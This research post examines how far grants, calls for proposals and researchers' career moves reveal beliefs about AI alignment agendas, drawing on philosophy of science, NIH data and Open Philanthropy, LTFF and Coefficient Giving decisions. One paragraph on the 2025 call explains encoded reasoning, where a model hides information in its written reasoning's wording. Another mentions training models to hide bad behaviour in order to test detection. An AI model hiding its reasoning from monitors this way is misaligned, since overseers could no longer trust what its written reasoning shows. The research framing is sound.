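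Funders have comparative advantages too. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* argues that most major funders make no grants below the hundreds of thousands of dollars, that many keep to well-established research areas, and that many worry too much about publicity to support controversial work. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which has since announced that it is closing, therefore tried to support small and unusual projects that others could not or would not fund, including work in areas they had abandoned for reasons other than expected impact. In a passage about areas with little or no funding, the piece also raises the possibility of the fund seeking out grants in AI control. One commenter suggested that the fund leave most early-career grants to Open Philanthropy and concentrate on what it did best, which was perhaps moving quickly. Because such a fund chooses its grants partly by what other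 funders leave out, those grants are a poor guide to which agendas its managers would have backed as the only funder.

### Why scientists might pursue the theory they doubt

Philosophers of science met the same problem when they asked how a community ought to divide its work. Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that an individual chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so everyone uses X-rays, and in his story "they are still working on the problem." The group would have done better to put some people on the less promising method.

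He accepts the reply that scientists can believe one theory while pursuing another, but argues that this distinction doesn't explain much on its own, since a scientist working alone who wants the truth should pursue the theory she thinks is more likely to be true. Pursuing the less likely theory begins to look rational only when other scientists are already pursuing the more likely one. If he is right, information about a single researcher would never be enough to interpret her choice.

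His model gives the best division exactly, on the simplifying assumption that the two methods cannot both succeed. With N researchers in total, the number who should work on the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln q(1) − ln q(2)) / 2k

where q(1) and q(2) are the prospects of the more and the less promising method. For agendas A and B, with 220 researchers and k at 0.01, the best division is 179 on A and 41 on B. If the field had fewer than about 139 people, all of them should work on A. At the best division, one more researcher adds the same amount to either agenda. An average newcomer who cared only about results would then have no reason to prefer one to the other, and her choice would tell an observer nothing, although A's chance of success would be about 33% and B's about 3%.

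Kitcher then replaces these high-minded scientists with selfish ones, who want the prize for being first and have an equal chance of it if their method succeeds. Each considers a method's p divided by the number of scientists using that method, instead of Δp. When the chance of success rises quickly with effort, selfish scientists divide in proportion to the methods' prospects. The table applies his model to 220 researchers who all believe q is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B.

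| What each researcher maximises | Division when k = 0.01 | Division when k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The field's chance of success | 179 on A, 41 on B | 117 on A, 103 on B |
| Her own chance of the prize | 220 on A, 0 on B | about 176 on A, 44 on B |

The same beliefs can lead to anything from a nearly even division of researchers to unanimity. The headcount matches the four-to-one ratio the researchers have in mind only when they are after the prize and k is high, and an observer would need to know both of those things.

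Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first as a way of allocating researchers among programmes. He argues that it works especially well when a second success adds little. He compares it with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards each scientist according to how much she raises her project's chance of success (Δp). A self-interested scientist under Marge would maximise Δp, and so would choose the same project as a pure altruist.

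In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) objected that both models assume scientists know who is working on what and how each project responds to effort. They simulated 500 scientists choosing, under the Marge scheme, between two projects that had the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach it. Each scientist could see only colleagues within a certain distance. When that distance was about 24 units, enough to see everyone, the scientists divided themselves well between the projects. At 12 units or fewer, most chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. They couldn't see how crowded the easier project was, so they overestimated what they would add to it.

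Muldoon and Weisberg also let the scientists disagree about how easy the projects were, but kept the average opinion correct. The errors were smaller. In the first comparison, between 1% and 7% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, depending on how widely opinions varied. The share rose to nearly 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty.

Alignment may be closer than most sciences to the small, tight-knit fields for which they accept the first assumption, since surveys such as Arb Research's list who is working on what. The second assumption seems much harder to defend. They argue that a project's chance of success can only be somebody's opinion, because the project's basic assumptions are either right or wrong, and that colleagues seldom have enough evidence to agree on a figure. An observer who uses her own best estimates of q, k and R may therefore infer a forecast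 that the chooser does not hold.

Some people also join or avoid an agenda because others have already worked on it. Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* simulates "followers", who lean towards what others have already discovered, and "mavericks", who avoid approaches that others have tried. When a maverick joins an empty agenda or a follower joins a crowded one, the choice is weak evidence that they think the agenda is promising.

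### When the blur is small

If two agendas are equally tractable and equally crowded, and the chooser would be equally good at both, then m, k and e^(−kR) cancel out when one effect is divided by the other:

Δp(A) / Δp(B) = q(A) / q(B)

An early-career generalist choosing between two similar interpretability projects, each with about a dozen people, should usually pick the one she considers sounder, which is also the one with the higher p, if she values success in either equally. Small differences in headcount matter little. With k at 0.01, ten extra researchers reduce a newcomer's effect by about 10%, while a hundred reduce it by 63%.

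Choosing a crowded agenda can reveal more about a researcher's beliefs than choosing an empty one. If k is 0.01 and she would be equally good at either of two agendas, one with 200 people and one with 20, her effect at the larger agenda is about one-sixth of what it would be at the smaller one because of crowding. If she still joins the larger agenda, she must think its approach is at least six times as likely to be sound. Since no probability exceeds 1, she must also give the smaller agenda at most a 17% chance of being sound. Most choices don't imply such a definite limit. But if k were 0.001, she would need to think the larger agenda only 1.2 times as likely to be sound. An observer would also first have to check that the smaller agenda had offered her a job, since the larger one probably has more vacancies.

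## Which other motives can produce the same choice?

The arithmetic so far assumes that people put their money or time where it will most raise an agenda's chance of success. Funders and researchers have other motives, several of which lead to the same grants and job moves that confidence in the agenda would.

### Hits-based giving

In its essay *Hits-based Giving* (2016), Open Philanthropy says it is open to supporting work that is more than 90% likely to fail, provided that the expected value is high enough. It is risk-neutral in this respect, so it would consider a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 premature deaths as promising as one certain to prevent 500.

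A funder can doubt each grant it makes and still be fairly confident that at least one will succeed. If it backs 20 unrelated agendas, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An observer who took each grant as an endorsement would overestimate p for all 20. The essay predicts a related misreading, that many outsiders will think the funder overconfident and underinformed.

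Such a funder may never have estimated p. According to the essay, staff would ideally assign a probability to every outcome, but in practice they can ask how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its goals, and how much harm if it were misguided. Those questions are about value, so a grant chosen this way is better evidence of a high V than of any particular p. The essay also gives examples of past successes, including the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which is often credited with starting the Green Revolution. These examples don't supply the missing probability, because the essay doesn't establish how many projects failed for each success.

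### Hedging

A funder may also spread its money because it doesn't trust its own ranking of the options. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the organisation's approach to AI as "spreading our bets" and supporting work that seems good across many possible futures. It adds that the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well.

A funder's doubt about its own judgment doesn't alone justify spreading money across agendas. A funder that cares only about expected benefit should give to whichever agenda offers the most per dollar, and move to the next only when returns on the first have fallen to the same level. Hedging in the stricter sense means accepting a lower expected benefit to reduce the risk of putting everything into the wrong agenda.

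A funder that hedges in this way may make choices that no forecast fits. In a hypothetical case, one project does 12 units of good if alignment is hard and none if it is easy, a second does the reverse, and a third does 5 units either way. At even odds, the first two are each worth 6 units on average, and at any other odds one of them is worth more. The third is always worth 5, so a funder that picks it gives up expected benefit however hard it believes alignment is, and an observer could not find a probability that explains the choice.

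More often, hedging hides how differently a funder rates the options. A funder might give $10 million each to interpretability and AI control while thinking one far more promising, and an observer could mistake the equal sums for equal confidence. But an even spread doesn't prove hedging. Coefficient Giving has also tried to make an extra dollar do about as much good in each of its funds, which can spread money widely even if the funder isn't averse to risk.

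### Paying to find out

A cheap pilot can be worth funding even when the full programme isn't, because the result shows whether to continue. If a programme costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of a success worth $100 million to the funder, its expected value is 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million. That is half its cost, so the funder shouldn't commit to the full cost at the start.

For $500,000, the funder could run a pilot first. If the full programme would succeed, the pilot has an 80% chance of a promising result, and if it would fail, a 10% chance. The overall chance of a promising result is

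0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135

A promising result would raise the programme's chance of success to 0.04 / 0.135, or about 30%. The full programme would then be worth about $20 million more than it cost. The chance of a promising result is 13.5%, so the option to continue is worth about $2.65 million, over five times the price of the pilot. A discouraging result would lower the chance of success to about 1%, and the funder would stop.

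With these figures, the pilot is better than doing nothing if p is above about 2%, and better than funding the whole programme immediately if p is below about 31%. An observer who knew all the costs and the pilot's reliability could therefore place the funder's p between those limits. Most grants don't imply an upper limit, and this one does only if the funder could have paid for the full programme and chose not to. An observer who treats the pilot only as a sign of confidence will probably overestimate p.

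In hindsight, a small early grant can look like a pilot even if it was small simply because the project was small. This may be true of the $250,000 that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave in 2019 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100. In a letter, Coefficient Giving's chief executive doesn't describe the first grant as a test, and writes that many of the organisation's most important grantees did not look that way at first.

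### Working on a theory without accepting it

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory (treating it as if it were true) and pursuing it (working on it). In *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Fischer (2025) illustrates acceptance with researchers deciding whether a drug is safe to give to a volunteer in a trial. Pursuit has a lower standard, and Laudan thought scientists often pursue theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals".

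The same distinction between accepting and pursuing applies to alignment agendas. A company would be accepting interpretability if it released a model because an interpretability tool had found no hidden goal in it. A researcher who spends three years building the tool is only pursuing interpretability, and might think that no one should rely on her work. Relying on a method is therefore better evidence of belief in it than working on it, though alignment research has so far produced few results that anyone has had to rely on in this way.

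Fischer argues that the decision to run an experiment depends on how much researchers would learn from it and how feasible it is, as well as on its likelihood of success. Fleisher's *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* examines what kind of reason such considerations give for working on a theory. For example, most geologists rejected continental drift for decades, and philosophers have since asked whether it was worth pursuing during that time. A geologist could have spent those years looking for evidence of drift without believing in it.

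*Rationally warranted promise* (2025) offers an economic account of when a theory is worth pursuing. Contrary to Kitcher's argument, a scientist working alone can have reason to pursue the theory she thinks less likely to be true if it is much quicker to test. For example, she might give one theory a 60% chance and a rival 10%, when a conclusive test would take ten years for the first and six months for the second. If she starts with the likelier theory and turns to the rival only if it fails, she can expect to spend 10 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 10.2 years. Starting with the rival reduces this to 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 years, so she should test the rival first even though she thinks it is probably false.

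An observer who ignored the costs of testing would get the ranking of the theories backwards. This mistake is most likely with young agendas that are cheap to test. It also affects how observers interpret departures, because a researcher may leave an agenda she still believes in after running all the informative experiments she could afford.

### The cost of changing direction

Researchers may also stay with an agenda because leaving it would be hard. Some of the best measurements of this difficulty come from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that set aside money for narrow topics. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) gives the typical sum as $2 million to $3 million and childhood brain tumours as an example topic. NIH applicants commonly propose their own projects, so these calls in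 effect offered scientists money to move towards somebody else's interests.

Myers compared each funding call with scientists' earlier publications, using an algorithm that gives extra weight to rare topics that two documents share. He then looked at who applied. If scientists skip a call that offers more money but is far from their previous work, and enter a smaller one that is closer to it, their decisions show how much money would compensate for the distance. His model also accounted for how many competitors each scientist could expect.

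Myers found that scientists would give up a fourfold increase in expected funding to work on a project one standard deviation closer to their previous research. To illustrate this fairly small distance, he describes a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. She would need about four times the funding to choose a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV over a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys. In his 2019 account, Myers estimated that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, more than any common NIH grant provides. Money had much less influence than similarity on who applied. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

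Changing fields can require new equipment, and a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000. Scientists' specialised knowledge and attachment to their subjects also make it harder to move. Alignment researchers seldom need laboratories, so they can probably move more easily than virologists. But a mathematician in agent foundations might still need a year or two to become useful to a team that runs experiments on large models.

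A researcher who has come to think another agenda is better may still stay with her current one, because switching would make her less productive at first. If she would produce 10 units of useful work a year by staying, or 4 a year for two years and then 13 a year by switching, then switching produces more in total only after six years. Her choice therefore depends on how long she expects the work to matter.

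| Years of work that will count | Output if she stays | Output if she switches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 2 × 4 + 3 × 13 = 47 |
| 10 | 100 | 2 × 4 + 8 × 13 = 112 |

With five years left, she should stay even though she now considers the other agenda 30% more productive, because it would have to be more than 40% better to justify moving. Researchers who expect advanced AI soon therefore have a stronger reason to keep doing what they already know. The number of people on an agenda partly reflects what they believed when they trained, so an observer who treats it as a measure of current opinion will overestimate support for older agendas and underestimate support for newer ones.

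Myers's estimates also come from choices, so they have the same weakness as other inferences in this area. NIH staff told Myers that they used the calls to fill gaps in what the agency was funding, and scientists probably already liked those topics less. Some may have ignored a call because they thought its topic was unpromising, and part of the measured "switching cost" would then be disbelief. Myers examines this possibility, but an observer who used his figures to correct for switching costs among alignment researchers could still remove some of the belief she was trying to measure.

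### Too few grantmakers

Funders need staff to find, assess and follow up grants, so when staff are scarce an area can go unfunded even though nobody at the funder doubts its value. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Some of this growth reflected a change of belief. The organisation had concluded that better AI models made experimental safety work more tractable, and that progress now depended more on money and talent than on finding useful research directions. But the technical team had also roughly tripled its headcount within a year, and even then it had only three grant investigators.

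Those investigators' expertise influenced which areas received money. A grantmaker on the team said that if one colleague hadn't joined, the team would have made fewer and less effective grants in interpretability and theory, because the grantmaker himself knew those areas much less well. That colleague had been the last candidate under consideration for the job. If he had turned it down, an observer would have seen less money going to interpretability and might have concluded that the funder was becoming less confident in it.

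In May 2026 Coefficient Giving's AI teams expected to make around $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from Good Ventures, the organisation's main funding partner. Two months earlier, Coefficient Giving had warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because scarce staff time might go into creating new organisations that could use much larger sums later. By May it had closed a call for proposals so that staff could do this work. An applicant could easily have mistaken the closure for a judgement on the kind of research the call had covered.

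When a commenter asked why several groups he admired still needed money, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving gave four possible reasons. The group might want a wider range of donors. It might be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet the funding bar. Coefficient Giving might have funded it recently and not yet had time to look again, or the group might still be in the queue. Only the second reason is a judgement about the expected benefit of another grant.

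A shortage of staff doesn't fully explain the funding gap. An outside critic argued that the organisation mostly doesn't fund work on the hardest parts of alignment because few of its grantmakers understand the technical arguments for it. If that is right, the gap reflects something between lack of time and disbelief, since people rarely think an approach is likely to work if they don't understand it. The funder also chooses whom to hire, and it is more likely to look for a specialist in an agenda it already takes seriously.

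Where staff time is scarcer than money, how staff spend their time may reveal more about their forecasts than how much they give. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its best grants were far above its funding bar, but that staff first had to recruit a founder or more or less build the organisation themselves. Spending months on that work suggests that staff expected a large benefit. The absence of a grant is much weaker evidence that they expected a small one, because they may have lacked the time to develop it.

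### When researchers follow the money

Researchers often work on an agenda because funders pay them to, so an observer who sees both groups favouring it may wrongly think they reached the same conclusion separately. A few donors dominate charitable funding for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's published grants in the area totalled roughly $400 million in 2025, and the next-largest source, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million.

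The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about whether agenda A or agenda B is better. A funder and two researchers each have a 70% chance of identifying the better one, and all three choose A.

| How the two researchers choose | Chance that A is better |
|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 93% |
| Each follows the funder half the time, at random | 80% |
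| Both always follow the funder | 70% |

In the last row, the researchers' choices add no information beyond the funder's opinion, and two hundred more researchers who chose in the same way would not change that.

Myers found direct evidence that grants affect what scientists work on. To separate the effect of money from the quality of the applicants, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their work moved closer to the topic of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years, which suggests that much of the shift lasted only while the funding did.

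Grantmakers in alignment can influence a project before anyone applies. One of Coefficient Giving's technical grantmakers said he spent most of his time trying to get better proposals, by writing calls for them, suggesting research agendas to promising people and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. One researcher initially asked him for $10,000 of computing. After several conversations, the researcher and a partner received $1 million to start a project in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs behave as intended. The pair founded a company, and said they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. Their choice of project is therefore evidence of the grantmaker's influence as well as their own beliefs.

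Researchers' choices can reflect a funder's beliefs even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 researchers favour interpretability and 50 favour agent foundations, and a funder supports 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. An observer who counts only funded researchers will see a four-to-one majority for interpretability, although opinion is evenly divided. Those without grants may leave the field or take jobs at AI companies, whose commercial needs also influence which work gets done. In a field that depends on newcomers, this selection probably matters more than researchers switching direction, since Myers found that it takes a lot to get an established scientist to switch.

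Seeking a grant can also reflect a researcher's confidence in herself. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) use researchers' willingness to pay for inputs to infer how productive they believe they are. Similarly, an alignment researcher may work hard to win money for an agenda because she expects to use it well, even if she doesn't think the agenda is more likely to succeed than its rivals.

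Researchers also influence funders. In its essay on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy said it generally aimed to support projects that excited well-informed people it trusted, and that its staff were sometimes friends with the people best suited to be both advisers and grantees. It recognised the risk of an intellectual bubble but thought it would miss some of its best opportunities if it avoided such relationships. When a few respected researchers persuade a funder, and its grants then draw in many more people, the original opinion appears three times in the evidence, in the researchers' own work, the funder's grants and the newcomers' careers.

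## What do grant writeups and calls for proposals show?

A list of payments cannot show which of these motives a funder had, but funders sometimes explain their reasons. An explanation is most useful when it covers what the funder refused to fund as well as what it funded, as the writeup for MIRI's 2016 grant does.

### The MIRI grant

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI's budget was then about $2 million a year. To help decide, Open Philanthropy reviewed five papers or results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy, all from its agent foundations agenda. Four were about how to assign sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check, and the fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

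Four technical advisors and eight outside academics took part in the review. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The funder wanted to know whether one more hire would contribute something valuable, so at its request MIRI's selection favoured newer staff. The review was therefore partly an attempt to estimate the marginal effect, Δp, which outsiders can't see.

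Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. According to the funder's summary, its advisors thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might have produced about as much in one to three years. The funder declined the larger grant because it concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and because it had a low opinion of the agenda's potential, though it called that opinion "particularly tentative".

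MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence about its progress. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed 90% of the time when progress was substantial and 95% of the time when it wasn't, an unfavourable review should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of substantial progress only from 50% to 49%. The funder knew of this prediction but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, apart from the long conversations it was already having.

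It then gave MIRI $500,000 for several reasons, only some of which concern the research.

| Stated reason | What it reflects |
|---|---|
| The funder was unsure of its own assessment, and the research could be very valuable if it was better than it seemed | Belief about agent foundations |
| MIRI might improve, partly because some staff were starting an agenda closer to machine learning | Belief about MIRI's future work, including a different agenda |
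| MIRI would add to the number of safety researchers and the variety of their approaches | Building the field |
| MIRI had explained early and in detail why it is hard to give AI the right goals, and had helped other researchers and organisations | Recognition of past work, and hope for further unexpected benefits |
| MIRI shared the funder's values, focused on AI risk and had room for more money | A practical opportunity to spend |
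| MIRI's senior staff had given the review a lot of time, and the funder expected to ask for more | Thanks, and payment for future help |

The first reason, doubt about a low estimate, is the only one directly about whether agent foundations would succeed. The funder didn't divide the $500,000 among the reasons, but it said that thanking MIRI for taking part would not justify the full amount. Its advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should receive something for its early work on AI's goals. So MIRI might have received some money even if they had all thought agent foundations was hopeless.

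The explanation also contains a conditional forecast. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

People who accept the same conditional forecasts can still disagree about how promising an agenda is. Suppose two funders both give agent foundations a 2% chance of being useful if deep learning produces advanced AI by 2036, and a 20% chance otherwise. The first funder thinks deep learning has a 30% chance of doing so, which makes her overall estimate 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%. The second puts that chance at 80%, which makes his estimate 5.6%. An observer who saw the second funder refuse a grant that the first had made might think they disagreed about the mathematics, when they disagree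 only about how soon advanced AI will arrive, and the amount of the grant would not correct that mistake.

### Dewey's 10%

In 2017 Dewey, who then led the funder's technical AI safety work, published his own assessment of "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that the five papers belonged to. He thought this work had about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers to build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity and relatively little other alignment research was done. He lowered the figure to about 10% to allow for other alignment research, and said the lower figure was the one that mattered for decisions.

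Dewey's 10% assumes that the research has already matured, so it is not his probability that the agenda will succeed. If the agenda's stated goal is a mature theory, the 10% is part of V, the value of success, and he gave no figure for p. If he thought the theory had a 30% chance of maturing, his probability that it would both mature and help would be 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%.

He thought 10% was high enough to justify supporting some of the work, since other funders were likely to neglect it and MIRI could easily use the money. But he expected it to do less to build the field than other safety research, because few AI researchers were interested in it. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence about whether its approach could work, and was ambivalent about funding its growth. He could therefore have refused to fund growth while still wanting MIRI to continue.

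Dewey's estimate also depended partly on MIRI's. He respected its researchers, and their optimism raised the lowest probability he would give their agenda. He thought there was more than a 1% chance that their views were closer to the truth than his. An observer who averaged his forecast with theirs would count some of their opinion twice.

Dewey wasn't sure what he and MIRI disagreed about. They might have had different views on whether the theory would apply to early advanced AI, or MIRI might have been more pessimistic about every alternative. He had talked with MIRI's researchers many times over five years, so someone trying to infer their forecast from their choice of agenda is unlikely to do better. His own colleagues disagreed with parts of his assessment, and he expected some of it to prove mistaken. The 10% was his own figure, and neither MIRI nor the rest of his organisation had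 adopted it.

### The renewal

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. This raised its annual support for MIRI from $500,000 to $1.25 million. The total was also larger than the $3 million over two years that it had declined to give in 2016.

Someone who saw only these amounts would probably have inferred that the funder was mildly hopeful about agent foundations in 2016 and much more confident by 2017. The first inference would be wrong, since the funder doubted the research and gave the money largely for other reasons. The second would be partly right, because an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Of the original five results,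 this was the only one that no outside academic had reviewed earlier, because MIRI had not yet written it up. Even after this review, the advisors' opinions on balance left the funder sceptical.

The funder said that the case for a "nontrivial chance" of the research proving extremely valuable had become much more robust. A funder that cares only about expected benefit should pay more for a more robust case only if the case raises its estimate of that chance, or if more money would help it find out whether the estimate is right. The funder didn't say how far its estimate had moved. An increase from 3% to 6%, for example, would double the expected value of the research, but the funder would still think the research would very probably fail.

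The other main reason, unrelated to MIRI's research, was that the funder had become less concerned about what a large grant to MIRI would signal. In 2016 it had made few grants in this area and worried that a large one would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. By 2017 it had made several more. The funder had therefore kept the first grant small partly because it expected people to infer its beliefs from the amount. An observer who compared the grants without knowing this would attribute too much of the increase to a change of mind about the research.

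### The 2025 call for proposals

Funders state what they want in a call for proposals before anyone applies, so a lack of good applicants in an area can't distort the call the way it distorts a list of grants. Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 areas of technical safety research in such a call. It starred seven as favourites, marked three with a dagger to warn that it would have a high bar for them, and left the other eleven unmarked.

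A star shows that the funder wants to know what the research would find, not that it expects the work to succeed. One starred area covers practical uses of "white-box" techniques, which examine a model's internal workings. The funder wrote that it expected many of the goals in this area to be beyond current interpretability techniques, and invited research into why those techniques fail. Most of the other starred areas involve testing AI systems and current safety methods, for example by looking for inputs that make models misbehave, or by training models to hide bad behaviour and then trying to detect it. An experiment of this kind can be worth funding whatever the result.

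The three areas marked with a dagger are more transparent architectures, conceptual work on AI risk, and "moonshots", meaning entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligent AI. Researchers working on transparent architectures try to design models that are easier to understand from the start. The funder considered this work promising in the abstract but thought it had historically been more intellectually appealing than tractable. The funder also said it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones.

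That lack of expertise could justify a high bar even if the area was as promising as any other. Suppose 20% of the proposals in each of two areas would be useful. In the first area, the funder's staff accept 90% of the useful proposals and 10% of the useless ones. They understand the second area less well, and accept 60% of the useful proposals and 40% of the useless ones. About 69% of their grants in the first area would be useful, compared with 27% in the second. An observer who took the dagger as a low estimate of p would be mistaking the staff's doubts about their own judgement for doubts about the research.

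The daggered conceptual area includes research into the nature of agency, which is close to MIRI's old agenda. The funder said that it might support such work, but that progress had historically been extremely difficult and divorced from real AI systems. Its technical advisors had raised similar concerns in 2016. A consistent view over nine years is better evidence of what the funder believes than any single grant, but we can't infer from it whether the funder would put the chance of success at 1% or 10%.

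Some preferences depended on the applicant. Estimating the probability that a model will misbehave in ways too rare to turn up in ordinary testing has no star, but the funder called it a favourite topic for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. It would be consistent for the funder to give a mathematician a grant for this topic and turn down an experimentalist, because the two have different comparative advantages.

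Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model could hide information in the wording of that reasoning, for example by starting with "Sure" or "Alright" to store the result of a calculation. The funder starred this problem, called encoded reasoning, partly because it thought most research on whether written reasoning is faithful had overlooked it. It also considered encoded reasoning riskier and easier to fix than other kinds of unfaithful reasoning. These judgements about importance, tractability and neglectedness don't imply that anyone is likely to solve the problem soon.

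The stars and daggers help an observer interpret the funder's later grants. The funder set a higher bar for transparent architectures, so a grant in that area suggests that the proposal impressed it more than a typical proposal in a starred area did. Simply counting grants would suggest the reverse, since the funder presumably makes fewer in daggered areas. The count would also partly reflect the call's advice that anyone considering several areas avoid those with a dagger.

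### Grants that narrowly miss

The Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and funded 263 of them, so a list of funded projects would leave out 70% of its decisions. A project that would be funded under one budget but not under a slightly smaller one is especially informative, because it gives both a minimum and a maximum for how much the fund valued it.

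The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023) shows which projects the fund might support at increasingly large budgets for the next six months. The fund's managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved it if the average score passed a threshold. The published examples are fictional blends of real applications, used to protect applicants' privacy.

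| Six-month budget at which the project gets funded | Score at that level | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A researcher with a machine learning PhD develops a new approach to interpretability | $120,000 |
| $5 million | At least 2.5 | A recent master's graduate works on safety evaluations with a senior researcher | $75,000 |
| $7.5 million | At least 2.0 | A computer science PhD graduate moves into agent foundations | $85,000 |
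| $10 million | Below 2.0 | A PhD student travels to present an alignment paper that the managers don't consider particularly impactful | $2,000 |

The fund would reject the agent foundations project if it had $5 million to spend and accept it if it had $7.5 million, so the managers' average score for the project would be between 2.0 and 2.5. The interpretability project would score above 2.9, so an observer could reasonably conclude that the fund would rather pay for that one.

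It would be much harder to conclude that the fund prefers interpretability to agent foundations in general. The agent foundations applicant in the example had received a grant to learn machine learning safety and had produced no substantial results. Long-Term Future Fund managers warned that the scores depend heavily on how good applicants are and how well they suit their projects. Scores far from the threshold were also rough, because managers were mainly trying to judge whether an application would pass it.

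The threshold changed for reasons unrelated to any agenda. It was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by August, when the fund had unusually few donations and unusually many good applications. A project that scored 2.7 would have won a grant in June but not in August, even if no manager's opinion of it had changed. Someone comparing the two months' grants might have thought the fund had lost confidence in that kind of work.

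Near-misses also show that people applied. If a fund has made no grants for an agenda, its managers may have rejected every proposal or never received one. In November 2023 the fund described ten more fictionalised projects that it had narrowly turned down for lack of money. One was $130,000 for a year of alignment research using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. Another was $100,000 to finish a PhD that included developmental interpretability, the study of how a model's internal structure forms during training. Timaeus had launched with these as its two main areas of work. The fund's managers thought the rejected projects were promising under many worldviews, so it would have been wrong to infer from the lack of such grants that they disliked the approach.

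A year later, the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of projects that it had narrowly accepted or rejected, without specifying which. A reader complained that he missed knowing the verdicts. For inferring beliefs, though, the verdicts matter less than how close the decisions were. If a project is almost exactly at the bar, its expected benefit is about equal to its cost multiplied by the benefit the fund requires per dollar:

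V × Δp ≈ bar × cost

The list included a $6,000 grant for weekend work replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs, and a $175,000 grant for three years of doctoral work on predicting AI behaviour. If both only just met the fund's bar, the fund expected about 29 times as much good from the second. Most lists of funded grants don't allow this comparison, because a $6,000 grant might have been far above the bar.

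Negotiation can narrow the limits further. The Long-Term Future Fund fairly regularly offers less than an applicant requested so that the project will pass the bar. If it refused to pay $100,000 for a project but would pay $80,000 for the same work, it valued the work between those amounts. Few funders publish such offers, and an observer would still need to know V to work out Δp.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

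Resolution is a nonprofit that aims to find ways to be confident, before anyone builds superintelligent AI, that it will be safe. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported in June that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus had founded it under the name Sequent. Coefficient Giving then awarded it $160 million, 320 times what MIRI received in 2016.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant to Resolution as the funder's largest ever for AI safety, and as an example of making a large bet from the start where the funder has "high conviction". It also says that transformative AI may arrive soon, that the funder wants to be generous to teams it believes in, and that organisations should grow now so they can use the new donations the funder expects later. It doesn't give a probability that Resolution's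 research will succeed, or explain whether the conviction is about the research, the team or the expected value of the bet.

We can try to infer a minimum from the amount, using the same calculation as for the hypothetical $1 million grant to agent foundations but with $160 million. The table shows how many percentage points the grant would have to add to the chance of success, under invented assumptions about what the funder will pay and how much risk success would remove.

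| Most the funder will pay per point of risk removed | Success removes 1 point | Success removes 10 points | Success removes 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1,600 (impossible) | 160 (impossible) | 32 |
| $100 million | 160 (impossible) | 16 | 3.2 |
| $1 billion | 16 | 1.6 | 0.32 |

All nine combinations were possible for a $1 million grant, but three are impossible here because no grant can raise a probability by more than 100 percentage points. A very large grant can therefore rule out some beliefs that a small one cannot. The other six combinations still range from about a third of a percentage point to 32 points. They assume that the funder is paying only for the chance that the research succeeds. If it is also paying to prepare the field for more money, the minimum could be much lower.

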